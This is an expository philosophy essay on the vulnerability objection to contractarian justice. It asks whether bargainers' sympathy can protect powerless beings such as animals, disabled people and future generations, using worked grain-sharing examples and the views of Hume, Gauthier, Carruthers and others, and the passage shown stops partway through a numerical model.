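# Can Those Without Bargaining Power Be Protected by the Sympathies of Those Who Have It?

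## Justice as a bargain, and who is left out of it

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those that benefit every party to the agreement. Philosophers have considered this view since Plato's time, and Thomas Hobbes gave it a modern form in 1651. Its present-day defenders are usually called contractarians. Its best-known difficulty concerns beings who have nothing to offer in such an agreement. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of such beings, rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment.

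Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat such beings with "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no right or property against us. If we wanted something they held, they would have to hand it over. Only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them.

The verdict rests on Hume's account of what justice is for. He held that the rules of property get all their force from being useful, and he argued for this by imagining cases where they would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared for everyone else as for himself, nobody would bother to distinguish mine from yours. After a shipwreck, when there is too little to go round, survivors may seize what they need without committing a crime. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, and the rules are useful there. They would not be useful in dealing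 with the weak species, because the strong lose nothing by ignoring the rules. (The creatures themselves would presumably find rules of property very useful, so the conclusion follows only if what matters is usefulness to those with the power to break the rules.) Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reads the passage as adding a rough equality of power to the moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness that justice needs. On her reading, justice holds among those who are vulnerable to each other, and humanity governs how we treat those to whom we are not vulnerable.

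Hume then turned to real cases. Animals, he said, are plainly in the position of the imaginary species. He was more guarded about native Americans, writing that the superiority of the European settlers "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them as towards animals, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The wording suggests that the settlers were wrong about their position, but Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume took the case no further, so it is hard to know on what grounds he would have called their conduct unjust as well as inhumane. His last example was women. In many nations, he said, men had reduced them to a similar slavery and denied them all property, and men acting together were physically strong enough to keep this up. Yet women were commonly able to break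 up this alliance by influencing individual men through their "insinuation, address, and charms", and so came to share in the rights of society.

"Gentle usage" can be a serious duty. Sugden argues that Hume took duties of humanity as seriously as duties of justice. He points to the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where a father is obliged to look after his children, and a rich man to share what he does not need with people in want. Sugden adds that eighteenth-century British law required every parish to provide relief for its destitute. But the weak creatures have no claim of their own under the rules that the strong have made with one another.

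### How the bargain works

Hume described farmers who could each save more of their crop by helping one another at harvest. Suppose that Ann and Ben bring in 10 sacks of grain each when they work apart, and 32 in total when they work together. The extra 12 sacks are the cooperative surplus, which is what the parties gain in total by reaching an agreement. The disagreement point is what each has if the talks fail, which here is 10 sacks each. Neither will accept less than 10, but many ways of dividing the 32 sacks would give both of them more.

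Contractarians disagree about which division rational people would agree to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the most developed modern version of the theory, David Gauthier argues that they would each give up the same proportion of the most they could gain. Ann could gain at most 12 sacks, if Ben took only his 10, and Ben could gain the same, so each concedes half and they end with 16 sacks apiece. The standard alternative in bargaining theory, the Nash solution, is the division that makes the product of the two gains largest. Here that is also 16 sacks each, since 6 times 6 is more than 5 times 7. Under either rule, Ben gets his share because Ann needs his help and he can withhold it.

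He might also get a share by being dangerous. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, observes that in theories of this kind people can contribute either by adding to the stock of resources or by holding back from something that would hurt or hinder the others, as when two musicians who each need quiet agree not to practise at the same time. Suppose that without an agreement Ben would raid Ann's barn, spoiling some of the grain, and that she would end the year with 6 sacks and he with 12. Peace and a shared harvest still yield 32 sacks, so the surplus is now 14. An even split of it leaves Ann with 13 sacks and Ben with 19, three more than he would get if he were unable to steal.

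The political philosopher John Rawls described the distribution such a bargain produces as "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractarianism* describes how Gauthier tried to keep threats out. He required that nobody enter the bargain having bettered himself by making others worse off, which would return Ann and Ben to 10 sacks each. Peter Vanderschraaf, another defender of justice as mutual advantage, objects that this builds a good deal of morality into the starting point, because people must respect one another's barns before they have agreed on anything. He thinks property rights should result from the agreement. The dispute matters for the weak as well as the strong, because the more protection a theorist builds into the disagreement point, the less the theory derives from mutual advantage alone.

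Now add Cara, who can neither work nor raid, has nothing of her own, and needs 4 sacks to live. If Ann and Ben feed her, they keep 14 sacks each. That is well above the 10 they would each have with no agreement, so all three are still better off than at the disagreement point. But Ann and Ben can leave her out and keep 16 each, because she adds nothing to their agreement and cannot disrupt it.

A small contribution would not get her included either. Suppose she could bring in 3 sacks. The harvest would rise to 35, but after she took the 4 she needs, Ann and Ben would have 15½ each, half a sack less than if they left her out. They would gladly admit her for 2 sacks, but she cannot live on that. Eriksson also draws the line at whether including a person enlarges or shrinks the other shares, and including many people who contribute something would shrink them.

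Here, a bargainer is someone whose cooperation or resistance matters enough to others to earn that person a place in the agreement. A powerless party, like Cara as she first appeared, is a being that has its own interests but can neither add to the bargainers' gains nor make them worse off by resisting.

### Whom it leaves out

In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier granted that his theory does not match the "plain duties" of ordinary morality in every respect, and that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Vallentyne, in *Distributive Justice*, attributes what he calls "a rather radical view" to Hobbes, Gauthier and the economist James Buchanan. On this view, we owe no justice to rational people too distant in space or time for us to deal with, to people whose cooperation doesn't benefit us, or to sentient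 beings without reason, among whom he counts many animals, children and adults with severe dementia.

The vulnerability objection holds that a theory with these consequences cannot be a theory of justice. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, uses the name for the complaint that justice as mutual advantage denies its protections and benefits to the most vulnerable members of society. Eriksson describes the intuition behind the objection. Many people think that if justice requires anything, it requires that nobody starve because they are ill or disabled, and that a theory on which illness and disability remove a person's claim gets justice backwards. Some critics argue that such a theory cannot protect the vulnerable, while others argue only that it does not guarantee their protection.

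The objection draws on a rival idea of justice as impartial concern for everyone. Brian Barry, its best-known advocate against the contractarians, held that we owe others this concern whether or not we depend on them, according to *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), a review of his work in Times Higher Education. On this view, Cara's claim to her 4 sacks would not depend on what Ann and Ben stood to gain.

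Self-interest can protect more people than the story of the three farmers suggests, because bargainers know that they may fall ill, have accidents and grow old. Ann and Ben might both want a rule that feeds whoever cannot work that year. Vanderschraaf built a model of this kind in his later book *Strategic Justice*. In each round, one player produces a good and decides how much of it to share with a partner. Active partners can destroy the good if they dislike the offer, while inactive partners can do nothing. The roles change at random, and the players punish anyone who refuses half to a partner with a clean record. Since everyone is inactive some of the time, everyone does better under a rule of sharing with all partners than under one of sharing only with those who can retaliate. Even a player whose partners are always inactive gains from the wider rule if she is inactive more than about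 29 per cent of the time.

Eriksson replies that the model covers people who are sometimes helpless, while the objection concerns people who always are. Once the players can tell who will never be able to provide, they do even better by sharing with everyone except those people, and a permanent and severe disability is usually easy to recognise. The proposal of a social insurance scheme for disabled people faces the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractors who know they are healthy would see no reason to pay premiums as high as those of people who already need care. So insurance covers injured workers and probably most children, who will one day be able to provide, but it leaves out people whose place no bargainer could ever expect to take.

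The powerless who remain differ from one another. Some can speak for themselves, but nobody with power listens. Hume's women without property were in this position, and so are many of the world's poorest people now. Their weakness comes largely from social arrangements and can end when those change. Hume thought that justice had spread from the family to the society, and then across societies, as people found more advantage in dealing with one another. Some of the people whom a rich country leaves out have already contributed to its wealth. Robert Goodin, whose argument Eriksson takes up, pointed to chains of production that cross national borders. The people who work in them have a claim even on the contractarian's own terms, though they may not be able to get anyone to honour it.

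Animals and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities will never speak, but a contract could still include them. As Eggers explains in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*, modern contractarians ask what people would agree to, without requiring anyone's actual consent, so a hypothetical agreement could include a silent party if the others gained by including it. Animals do add to what human beings produce, but their usefulness gives them nothing to bargain with. A farmer gets an ox's labour with a yoke and would get no more by offering it terms. Critics of excluding animals have pointed to real cooperation between species, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice notes that their arguments rely mainly on the example of dogs.

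Because future people do not exist yet, they have less bargaining power than an ox, which can at least resist mistreatment. People born two centuries from now can do nothing to us or for us, whatever we leave them, while our choices help determine how they will live and which of them will be born. Growth in trade may give the distant poor some bargaining power, but it will give future people none, and no bargainer needs insurance against becoming one of them.

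Contractarians usually reply that the agreement protects all of these indirectly, because some of the bargainers care what happens to them and want them protected.

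## The reply: covered because a bargainer cares

The reply starts from the fact that people do not bargain only for themselves. A parent wants safety for a child, and a dog's owner wants it for the dog. Sympathy, in the sense that matters here, is a bargainer's preference that another being fare well for that being's own sake. A carer is a bargainer who has sympathy for a powerless party. If a powerless party is safe only because some bargainer wants it to be, its protection is indirect. The argument that such protection will exist has five steps:

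1. Some bargainers care about the powerless.
2. What people agree to depends on their preferences, whatever those preferences are about.
3. So carers will ask for rules that protect the powerless.
4. The other bargainers will accept those rules in return for something they value more.
5. So the agreement will protect the powerless.

Take Ann, Ben and Cara again, and suppose that Cara sleeps in an empty shed that Ben would like to use for storage, which would be worth one sack of grain a year to him. Ann is fond of Cara and would give up to three sacks a year to let her stay. If Ann gives Ben two, she and Ben are each one sack better off than if he had taken the shed, and Cara keeps her shelter. Now suppose that the shed is worth five sacks to Ben. Ann will not pay that much, so Cara sleeps outside. Cara may freeze without the shed, but her need for it affects the outcome only to the extent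 that Ann cares.

Some bargainers almost certainly care about the powerless, but their sympathy is uneven. The philosopher Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, complained that a theory of this kind covers only those animals in which enough people take a sentimental interest. The argument needs bargainers who care about each kind of powerless being, since people who care about dogs may not care about eels.

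Contractarians have a good reason to let carers' preferences into the bargain. They try to derive morality from whatever people want, so they have no prior moral standard for keeping Ann's wish for more grain and discarding her wish that Cara have a roof. (Gauthier did discard it, by assuming that no party to the bargain takes an interest in the others' interests, an assumption he called non-tuism.) But once wishes about other people count, the unwelcome ones count too. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers (1992) observes that some people care deeply about animals, while others care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, make love and worship.

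Carruthers, a contractualist, takes moral rules to be those that rational agents could all freely accept if they wanted to reach agreement, so bargaining strength plays no part. He concludes that nobody can reasonably reject a rule merely because it offends one of her concerns, since everyone could then reject nearly every rule. A contractarian can reach a similar limit from self-interest. Everyone is in a minority about something, so everyone gains if majorities stop meddling. The bargainers might make an exception for wishes that are strong and almost universal. The wish that animals not suffer for nothing would probably qualify, but the wish that nobody eat them would not.

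Carers need an agreement because their own kindness does not restrain other people. Ann can feed Cara without anyone's consent, but she cannot keep Ben out of the shed without his. Ben will agree to stay out only if he gets something worth more to him than the shed, and Ann has a limited amount to offer, which she may decide to use for something else. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, defends the inclusion of some animals, but grants that their advocates' demands may carry too little weight in bargaining to give the other contractors a reason to agree. Almost nobody would lose anything from a rule against kicking dogs, but a rule against slaughtering cattle would deprive most people of something they enjoy, so its supporters would have to offer a great deal. The conclusion therefore holds only for protections that are worth more to the carers than the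 harm is worth to everyone else, and only if the carers can put an offer together.

### Sympathy for the poor as a public good

When there are many carers, they may find it hard to make any offer, because each would like the others to pay. Economists studied this problem in the case of the poor. Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, argued that if the rich care how the poor fare, taxing the rich to support the poor can be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a 2022 history of their theory, describes them as treating transfers to the poor as a public good, something everyone can enjoy once anyone has paid for it, like the light from a lighthouse. A public good that many people want for moral reasons, so that each gains when the others pay for it, is a moral public good.

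Very weak sympathy can be enough. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, imagines people who give the well-being of strangers 0.00001 of the weight they give their own. Suppose there are a million such people, and a pound does each of them one unit of good but does a poor person two. None of them will give a pound alone, because the giver would lose one unit and get back only 0.00002 of a unit in satisfaction. But if a tax takes a pound from each of them for the poor, each contributor loses one unit directly and about ten more through sympathy for the other contributors, and gains twenty through sympathy for the poor. Each contributor therefore comes out about nine units ahead.

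The result depends on having enough contributors. With fewer than about 100,000, the same tax would leave each of them worse off, because losing his own pound would matter more to him than the good done by the rest. Every contributor must also care at least slightly. One with no sympathy loses his pound and gains nothing, so the tax is not a Pareto improvement unless the others compensate him.

The concern also has to be of the right kind. In a later chapter, Hochman and Rodgers describe the better-off as concerned either with the well-being of the poor or with how the poor choose between consumption and leisure. A taxpayer who mainly wants the poor to work will favour a benefit with conditions attached, whatever the poor would prefer. A bargain can satisfy his preference about the poor, but that preference is not sympathy.

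The main criticism of the theory, which Hochman and Rodgers report in the same chapter, is that poor people vote. Government transfers may therefore result mostly from the political power of those who receive them, and little from the feelings of those who pay. A poor citizen with a vote is a bargainer, even if a weak one, so the existence of welfare states does not prove that sympathy protects people with no power. Buchanan, the economist whom Vallentyne grouped with Hobbes and Gauthier, at first gave an even broader argument for redistribution than Hochman and Rodgers had, according to *The Hardest of All the Problems*. He had largely abandoned it by the mid-1970s.

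### Wronging the carer and wronging the victim

Suppose the bargain succeeds, and a rule now forbids Ben to hurt Ann's dog. If he hurts it anyway, he may have wronged only Ann, or the dog as well. People who say a contract "covers" animals often don't make clear which they mean. *Moral Status*, a chapter on the concept, illustrates the difference with a painting. Someone who destroys it for no reason may wrong the people with a legitimate claim to it, but does not wrong the painting. A being has moral standing if we owe something to it, and not only to those who care about it, and can therefore wrong it.

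Property is the clearest case in which only the carer is wronged. Carruthers says that your property rights oblige me not to kill your dog, just as they oblige me not to set fire to your car. But they don't protect wild animals without owners, and they don't protect your dog from you, just as they don't stop you from battering your own car.

A 2014 contractarian proposal offered "protectorate status" as an improvement on property. A being has this status when someone with enough power to earn rights in the bargain insists that nobody harm it, and would rather punish offenders than let the harm happen. The status can also arise without threats, where everyone finds that restraint is in their interest. A protector need not have acquired the animal and claims no exclusive control over it. For example, someone who claims protectorate status for a herd of an endangered species does not stop others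 from studying the herd, but claims that nobody, including himself, may harm it.

How much protection this gives depends on what people want. According to the proposal, the great majority of people in present-day North America find cruelty disgusting, so all animals there can have protection against it. Cruelty here means violence that is unnecessary or out of proportion to what it achieves. Most North Americans accept killing animals for a benefit such as meat, so animals have no protection against that, though they would gain it if most people became vegans and were willing to enforce the change. The proposal also gives some animals rights of their own because of what people can get from them. A dog can withhold its affection from someone who mistreats it, so it can gain a right against abuse. A cow has rights to food, protection and health care, because she yields little milk or meat without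 them, but she has no right to her life. If an animal has only protectorate status, we owe our restraint to its protector, and the animal loses that status if the protector dies or loses power.

Christopher Morris had already described a stronger result in *Moral Standing and Rational-Choice Contractarianism* (1991). He distinguished primary moral standing, which belongs to those who can benefit one another by mutual restraint, from secondary moral standing, which they can confer on others. They confer it by agreeing to rules under which they owe something to a being that could never have bargained for it.

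Cohen adopted the distinction and applied it to animals in a 2007 article and again in the later one. He thinks it lets contractarians say that we owe infants direct consideration, and that some animals could have a similar claim on us. His example of an animal that may lack such a claim is the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva yields compounds useful in treating diabetes. Contractors might well forbid the pointless destruction of Gila monsters, but a person who tortured one might wrong only other human beings.

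Standing of this kind varies in how many people it binds, how many of an animal's interests it covers, and how strict it is. Cohen expects the contractors to favour their own species and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) he argues that a contract can still justify equal standing in some respects for human persons, and enough standing for many animals that they are owed what we ordinarily call decent treatment.

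Secondary standing would differ in practice from merely protecting the carer's interest. Ann could release Ben from a duty he owed to her, or sell him permission to beat the dog, but she could do neither if he owed the duty to the dog. The duty to the dog would also continue after Ann's death, for as long as the rule stands.

The duty would also be harder to override. Carruthers imagines being stuck in a mine-shaft because somebody has parked a cherished Mercedes across the entrance and will not move it for five days. Even if Carruthers is in no danger, he may surely wreck the car to get out, and the owner would have to admit that this was reasonable. No parent could take the same view of someone who had killed their child to get out. People will therefore not accept rules that protect their children only as property. Carruthers argues that a society with such rules would be unstable, because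 many people would be unable to live by them.

If morality comes from an agreement, everyone's standing is conferred by others, so being conferred doesn't make the standing of those without bargaining power any less real. Ben has a claim on Ann only because they have both accepted rules that benefit them both. Similarly, a foreigner naturalised by a parliament is a real citizen, even though her citizenship came from other people's votes. The reason for a rule also doesn't settle to whom we owe the duty. In *Animals, Fundamental Moral Standing, and Speciesism*, Copp (2012) maintains that we have duties directly to animals, although he works within a theory that ties morality to the needs of human societies.

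Secondary standing is less secure than Ben's. If Ann tried to rewrite the agreement at Ben's expense, he could stop helping with the harvest. Neither Ann's dog nor Cara can do anything comparable. If the carers lose interest, or can no longer offer the others enough in return, the others have no reason to keep a rule that burdens them, and the secondary standing ends with the rule. So Morris and Cohen do describe more than a carer's property right, since the rule changes what people owe and to whom. But on their theory, which beings have standing, and for how long, still depends on the bargainers' attitudes.

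### Alone in space with a cat

Carruthers invented a case in which other people's feelings play no part. Astrid is an astronaut whose rocket is taking her out of the solar system for good, beyond all human contact. She has a cat with her, and the Mona Lisa, which she legitimately owns. After some years she becomes bored. Suppose she takes the glass off the painting and uses it as a dartboard. Carruthers would regret her philistinism, but he does not think she does anything wrong, because nobody else was ever going to see the picture again. Now suppose she ties the cat to the wall and throws darts at it instead. This does seem wrong. Yet if the only objection to hurting animals is that it distresses the people who love them, the two cases are alike, since nobody will ever know about either.

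The same reasoning has consequences on Earth. If distress is what counts, rules need only forbid suffering that people cannot avoid seeing. Factory farms and laboratories are mostly out of sight, and Carruthers thinks that one could tell people who object to them, "If it upsets you, don't think about it." In his 1994 reply, *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail points out that people do think about it and do suffer, so their distress is as good a reason against cruelty out of sight as against cruelty in public. He concedes that it would give no reason against a truly secret farm. He doubts that rational contractors would allow companies so much secrecy, but this does not help Astrid's cat.

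The reply is stronger if it appeals to what carers want instead of how they feel. Someone with sympathy for cats wants them not to suffer, which is different from wanting not to hear about it. A father who hopes his daughter is happy abroad does not get what he hopes for if she is miserable and hides it in her letters. Similarly, people on Earth could have wanted, and bargained for, a rule against tormenting cats anywhere. Astrid would break that rule even if they never found out, and if the rule gave cats standing, she would wrong the cat.

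On a theory of mutual advantage, however, Astrid may have no reason to obey the rule, because she has nothing more to gain from anyone. This problem is not specific to animals, since she would have just as little reason to keep a promise to her sister at home. A different problem is that the rule exists only because some bargainer cared about cats. If no bargainer on Earth had ever cared what happened to them, nobody would have asked for the rule, and the agreement would contain nothing for Astrid to break, but the darts would hurt the cat just as much.

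### Cruelty as a fault of character

Carruthers concludes that the feelings of animal lovers cannot explain what Astrid does wrong, and he looks for the explanation in Astrid herself. In *Contractualism and Character*, a later chapter of the same book, he argues that some acts are wrong because of what they show about the person who does them. One of his examples is Jane, a doctor relaxing in a hotel bar during a medical conference when a man collapses in front of her. She is too lazy to get up. She knows that plenty of other doctors are in the room, and they soon come to his aid, so her laziness does him no harm. She has still behaved badly, because she has shown that she lacks compassion.

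Carruthers argues that rational people agreeing on rules would take an interest in character, because we do many things out of habit or on impulse, and because everyone needs help at some time. They would agree that each of them should try to develop a ready sympathy for other people's suffering. Sympathy for animals comes as a side-effect. Someone who torments a cat for amusement shows an indifference to suffering that could also appear in her treatment of people. Astrid will never meet another person, but she had the same duty as everyone else to try to become the sort of person others would want to live with, and she has failed in it. A kind person in her place would spare the cat for its own sake, not because of this reasoning. The theory explains only why it is good that people are like that.

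On this account, the cat's protection now depends on a psychological connection between how people treat animals and how they treat one another, rather than on anybody caring about the cat. Carruthers thinks this connection is loose. A technician who tests detergents on animals, or a farm-hand whose animals suffer, may be as sympathetic a friend as anyone. Neither need be cruel, because both are earning a living, which is not a trivial motive.

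The connection also varies with custom. People in modern Western societies treat their pets as honorary humans and teach small children what cruelty is by telling them not to pull out the cat's whiskers. Carruthers says that in a society without such habits, people might slowly strangle a dog because they believed it made the meat taste better, and this might reveal nothing about their attitudes to human beings. He accepts that this leaves animals with a "fairly minimal and culturally determined place" in morality.

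Carruthers even thinks that his own society should weaken the connection between how people treat animals and how they treat one another, because concern for animals diverts attention from people who are starving. If people learned to hurt animals without becoming harsher to one another, the argument from character would give animals less protection, although they would suffer as much. So under Carruthers's alternative, the protection of animals does not depend on whether anyone cares about them, but it still depends on human attitudes.

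Boonin-Vail thinks that the argument from character protects animals far better than Carruthers allows. Farm-hands can often earn a living in some other way, and rational contractors could prefer an economy that offers different jobs. Customers have even less of an excuse, because someone who chooses meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne would not go hungry without the meat. Their motive is trivial, and paying someone else to inflict the suffering does not make them less indifferent to it. If contractors would condemn such indifference in Astrid, they should also condemn it in shoppers. That would be a large gain for farm animals, though their protection would still depend on the contractors' worries about how callous people treat other people.

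Boonin-Vail also challenges the line Carruthers draws between animals and human beings. Carruthers believes that infants and people with severe senility are not rational agents, but that contractors would give them full moral standing anyway. He argues that excluding some human beings would invite abuses against others, and that people could not live with a rule that left out their own children. Carruthers holds that these benefits to the contractors are enough to make the standing real. Yet he has also argued that the contractors would want people to act for the sake of the animals themselves. If the contractors' own reasons for wanting a being treated as mattering in its own right are enough to give it standing, then animals have standing too. Carruthers calls the standing of animals an illusion that comes naturally to kind people, but Boonin-Vail replies that the standing of infants is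 then an illusion as well. In another version of Astrid's story, her senile grandfather is in the rocket with her, and on Boonin-Vail's reasoning his claim against her is of the same kind as the cat's.

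## What happens when sympathy is counted in the bargain

The reply to the vulnerability objection works only if the bargainers' sympathies influence what they agree on. Gauthier rules this out by assuming non-tuism, a word he borrowed from the economist Philip Wicksteed (*tu* is Latin for "you"). He knew that real people care about one another, but he thought their feelings should not help set the terms on which they cooperate. If he was right, Ann cannot bring up Cara when she bargains with Ben, and their agreement will contain nothing for Cara.

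### Exploitation through affection

Near the start of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier gave his main reason for not counting sympathy. He thought that caring about others makes life better but can also lead people to put up with arrangements that would be a plain loss to them if they cared for nobody. A woman who spends twenty years looking after her husband's parents may do it gladly. If her gladness is counted as a benefit, the exchange looks fair, because the family gets the care and she gets the satisfaction of giving it. Gauthier wanted to know whether she would still benefit overall if that satisfaction were not counted.

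Later in the book, Gauthier linked this to a concern of feminist thinkers, "that sociability not be a basis for exploitation" (quoted in Morris, 1988, *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*). More recently, Cantillon and Lynch (2017) have argued that the work of loving and looking after people falls very unequally on women, and that this is arguably the main way in which women are exploited as women. As Van Schoelandt (2022) acknowledges in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Gauthier thought that fellow-feeling could be exploited, not that it usually is.

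Dimock (1999) gives the fullest defence of his position in *Defending Non-Tuism*. She begins with a passage by the philosopher Jean Hampton, who held that good marriages and friendships need not be centrally concerned with justice, but that neither person may use the other's love to the other's detriment. Dimock cannot simply call such use unfair, because a contractarian has no standard of fairness until the bargain supplies one. She has to show that people who care about others would themselves do better by keeping that care out of the bargaining.

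Her argument uses a case, suggested by the philosopher Bob Bright, in which one of three bargainers values another's gains half as much as her own. In a version with grain, Ann, Ben and a third farmer, Dan, can bring in 30 sacks together but nothing if any of them stays away. If sympathy is left out, they get 10 each. Now suppose that Ann values a sack for Dan as much as half a sack for herself, and that this sympathy is counted in the bargain. The most each could have hoped for is 30 sacks, so under Gauthier's rule of equal proportions Ben and Dan now get 12 each and Ann gets 6. Dan's 12 sacks count as a gain of 6 for Ann, so on paper all three gain the equivalent of 12 sacks.

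Ann has 4 fewer sacks because of her affection for Dan, and 2 of them have gone to Ben, whom she doesn't care about. She would have done better to keep quiet, take her 10, and give Dan 2 of them afterwards. Dan would still have 12, and she would have 8. Dimock holds that Ben has no claim to a share of the pleasure Ann takes in Dan's good fortune, meaning only that Ann and Dan have no reason to concede it to him. Ann would be better off if her affection played no part in the bargain, though Dimock does not say that Ann would be better off without the affection itself.

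Gauthier also argued, first in conversation with Morris and later in print, that if Ann speaks up for Dan as well as herself, Dan's interests count twice, through his own demands and through hers, while Ben's count only once. Bright answered that bargaining corrects for this, because Ben won't agree to any relative gain for Dan without a matching gain for himself. In the grain example, Dan and Ben each gain 2 sacks.

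That answer works for Gauthier's rule, but not for the Nash solution. The product of gains is largest when Dan gets 20 sacks, Ben 10 and Ann none. Ann's half-share in Dan's satisfaction then counts as 10, so the product is 10 times 10 times 20, or 2,000, against 1,500 for an equal split. Dan does end up with more than Ben, but Ben still has the 10 sacks he would have had anyway, and any complaint would be Ann's.

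Double counting is no reason to ignore sympathy for people without bargaining power. Cara makes no demands of her own, so if Ann speaks for her, Cara's interests are counted only once.

### The case for letting it in

Dimock says that the philosophers Morris, Peter Vallentyne and Donald Hubin had examined the defences of non-tuism one by one and found that all of them failed. Vallentyne objected that the assumption does not suit a theory meant to ground morality in rationality alone.

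Hubin (1991), in *Non-tuism*, sharpened the complaint by asking why anyone should keep the agreement. Gauthier set out to show that real people have reason to obey moral rules. He had criticised other philosophers, no doubt including Rawls, for deriving principles from a choice made in special circumstances, because this fails to show that it is rational to comply with them in actual circumstances. Hubin thinks that non-tuism exposes Gauthier to the same criticism. Suppose that an imaginary Ann who cares for nobody would let Ben have the shed where Cara sleeps. The real Ann would have given three sacks a year to keep Cara in it. She can reasonably ask why she should stand by a deal that suits only someone with different feelings. Hubin accepts that if all of people's real preferences count, there may be far fewer situations in which everyone gains from a bargain than Gauthier believed.

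In Gauthier's defense, Morris suggested that ignoring some preferences makes sense if the purpose is what he called a fundamental evaluation, which judges a practice without relying on attitudes that the practice itself has produced. If generations of unequal marriages have taught women to be content with little, their contentment is poor evidence that the marriages are fair. But Gauthier also held that value depends only on people's considered preferences, which gives him no ground for trusting some of them less than others. Morris conjectured that Gauthier could defend the assumption of self-interest only by giving up that account of value. Even then, the rationale would not justify ignoring every kind of sympathy. Ann's feeling for Cara need not come from any arrangement between Ann and Ben, and if it does not, there is no reason to leave it out of a fundamental evaluation of their arrangement.

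Both Morris and Hubin mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan. Two boys find a cake. One wants all of it, and the other wants to share it equally. An adult tells them to compromise by giving the first boy three quarters. Hubin supposes that the second boy's wish comes from concern for the other boy and not from a moral principle. He measures how well the wish is satisfied by dividing the smaller piece by the larger. If having no cake has zero value for both boys, Gauthier's rule gives the first boy about 62 per cent of the cake, while the Nash solution would give them half each. So whether a considerate person loses by having his consideration counted depends partly on the bargaining rule, which contractarians disagree about.

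In a 1988 reply to his critics, Gauthier proposed a smaller role for non-tuism, but he called this provisional and said he would be pleased to find that a less radical change was enough. Hubin thinks a more radical change is needed, and that Gauthier should have been pleased to drop the assumption altogether.

Non-tuism, strictly understood, may not even stop Ann from speaking for Cara. Wicksteed's own version was narrower than Gauthier's. It let a man buying food for his family care a great deal about his wife and children, so long as he ignored the shopkeeper's interests. Dimock similarly allows general wishes about how well off people in society should be, on the ground that they concern people one is not dealing with in the relevant sense. Ann isn't dealing with Cara, so on this reading her wish can still count. Hubin notes that contractarians usually bring animals into the theory in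 this way.

Morris reports that Gauthier was troubled by one variant of Morris's case of Charles and Becassine, in which Charles cares about Becassine and insists in the hypothetical bargain that she be given moral standing. Morris at first failed to understand the philosopher Wayne Sumner's view that the bargainers' concerns help to determine who has standing, but he later accepted it. The narrow reading of non-tuism, however, does not address Gauthier's original worry, because Ben can exploit Ann's affection for Cara just as well as her affection for him.

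### Hatred counts too

If Ann's wish that Cara be fed counts simply because Ann has it, then Ben's wish that Cara go hungry counts too. Morris describes a person's preferences as a weighted sum of her own interests and someone else's. A positive weight on the other person's interests makes her an altruist to some degree, and a negative weight means she wants that person to do badly. The idea of a bargain gives no reason to count positive weights and ignore negative ones.

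Recent contractarians have mostly accepted that their theories must work with the desires people actually have. Van Schoelandt reports that Vanderschraaf's theory allows for altruism and concern for one's community, and that Michael Moehler, another defender of a Hobbesian theory, explicitly allows for envy, hate and other antisocial desires. Contractarians who exclude sympathy can no longer say that the powerless are protected because somebody cares about them, but those who include it must also include hatred, which may leave the powerless worse off than if nobody had taken any notice of them.

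One solution would be to let bargainers shun people with ugly preferences. Gregory Kavka invented the Inequality Glutton, a man who wants above all to have more than others, as a problem for Gauthier's theory. Morris suspects that other people would see no benefit in letting such a man join them until he gave up this desire. That may be so, but shunning him helps only people who can refuse to cooperate with him. Someone who hates Cara can still be a reliable partner to everybody at harvest time. Only Ann has a reason to shun him, and she has to weigh that reason against half the grain.

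A general agreement not to meddle would keep Ben's hatred out of the bargain, but it would also keep out most of what Ann wants to say. Admitting only the kind wishes would require a moral standard prior to the agreement, which a contractarian of Gauthier's type does not have.

Dimock's advice to keep sympathy out of the bargain still allows gifts, since Ann can spend her share as she likes afterward, but a gift of food would not keep Ben out of Cara's shed.

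### What one carer can get for Cara

A small model shows how much Cara might gain if sympathy counts. Suppose Ann and Ben together bring in 100 sacks, and without an agreement all three have nothing. Ann and Ben divide the harvest by the Nash solution. Ben cares only about his own sacks. If Ann also cared only about her own, they would take 50 each.

Suppose first that Ann values every sack Cara gets at half a sack of her own. If she hands one over, she loses a whole sack and gains half a sack's worth of satisfaction, so she keeps it. The same is true at nine tenths or any other fraction below one, so Cara gets nothing, however hungry she is. If Ann values Cara's sacks even slightly more than her own, she hands over all 50. Very few people care more about a stranger's gains than about their own, so in this version of the model the powerless almost always get nothing from sympathy.

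Dan gained much more than Cara from the same affection. When Ann valued each of his sacks half as much as one of her own, the Nash solution raised his share from 10 sacks to 20. Unlike Cara, who made no demands that anyone had to satisfy, Dan was already a bargainer, and Ann's fondness meant that she lost less by satisfying his demands.

Real sympathy probably works differently, because most people care far more about saving someone from starving than about giving a tenth sack to someone who has nine. Suppose instead that Ann values Cara's first sack as much as 5 of her own, 4 sacks as much as 10, and 9 sacks as much as 15, so that the value is five times the square root of the number of sacks Cara has. Ann will want Cara to have more grain until she values the next bit no more than the same amount in her own barn. She reaches that point when Cara has 6.25 sacks, which give Ann as much satisfaction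 as 12.5 sacks of her own.

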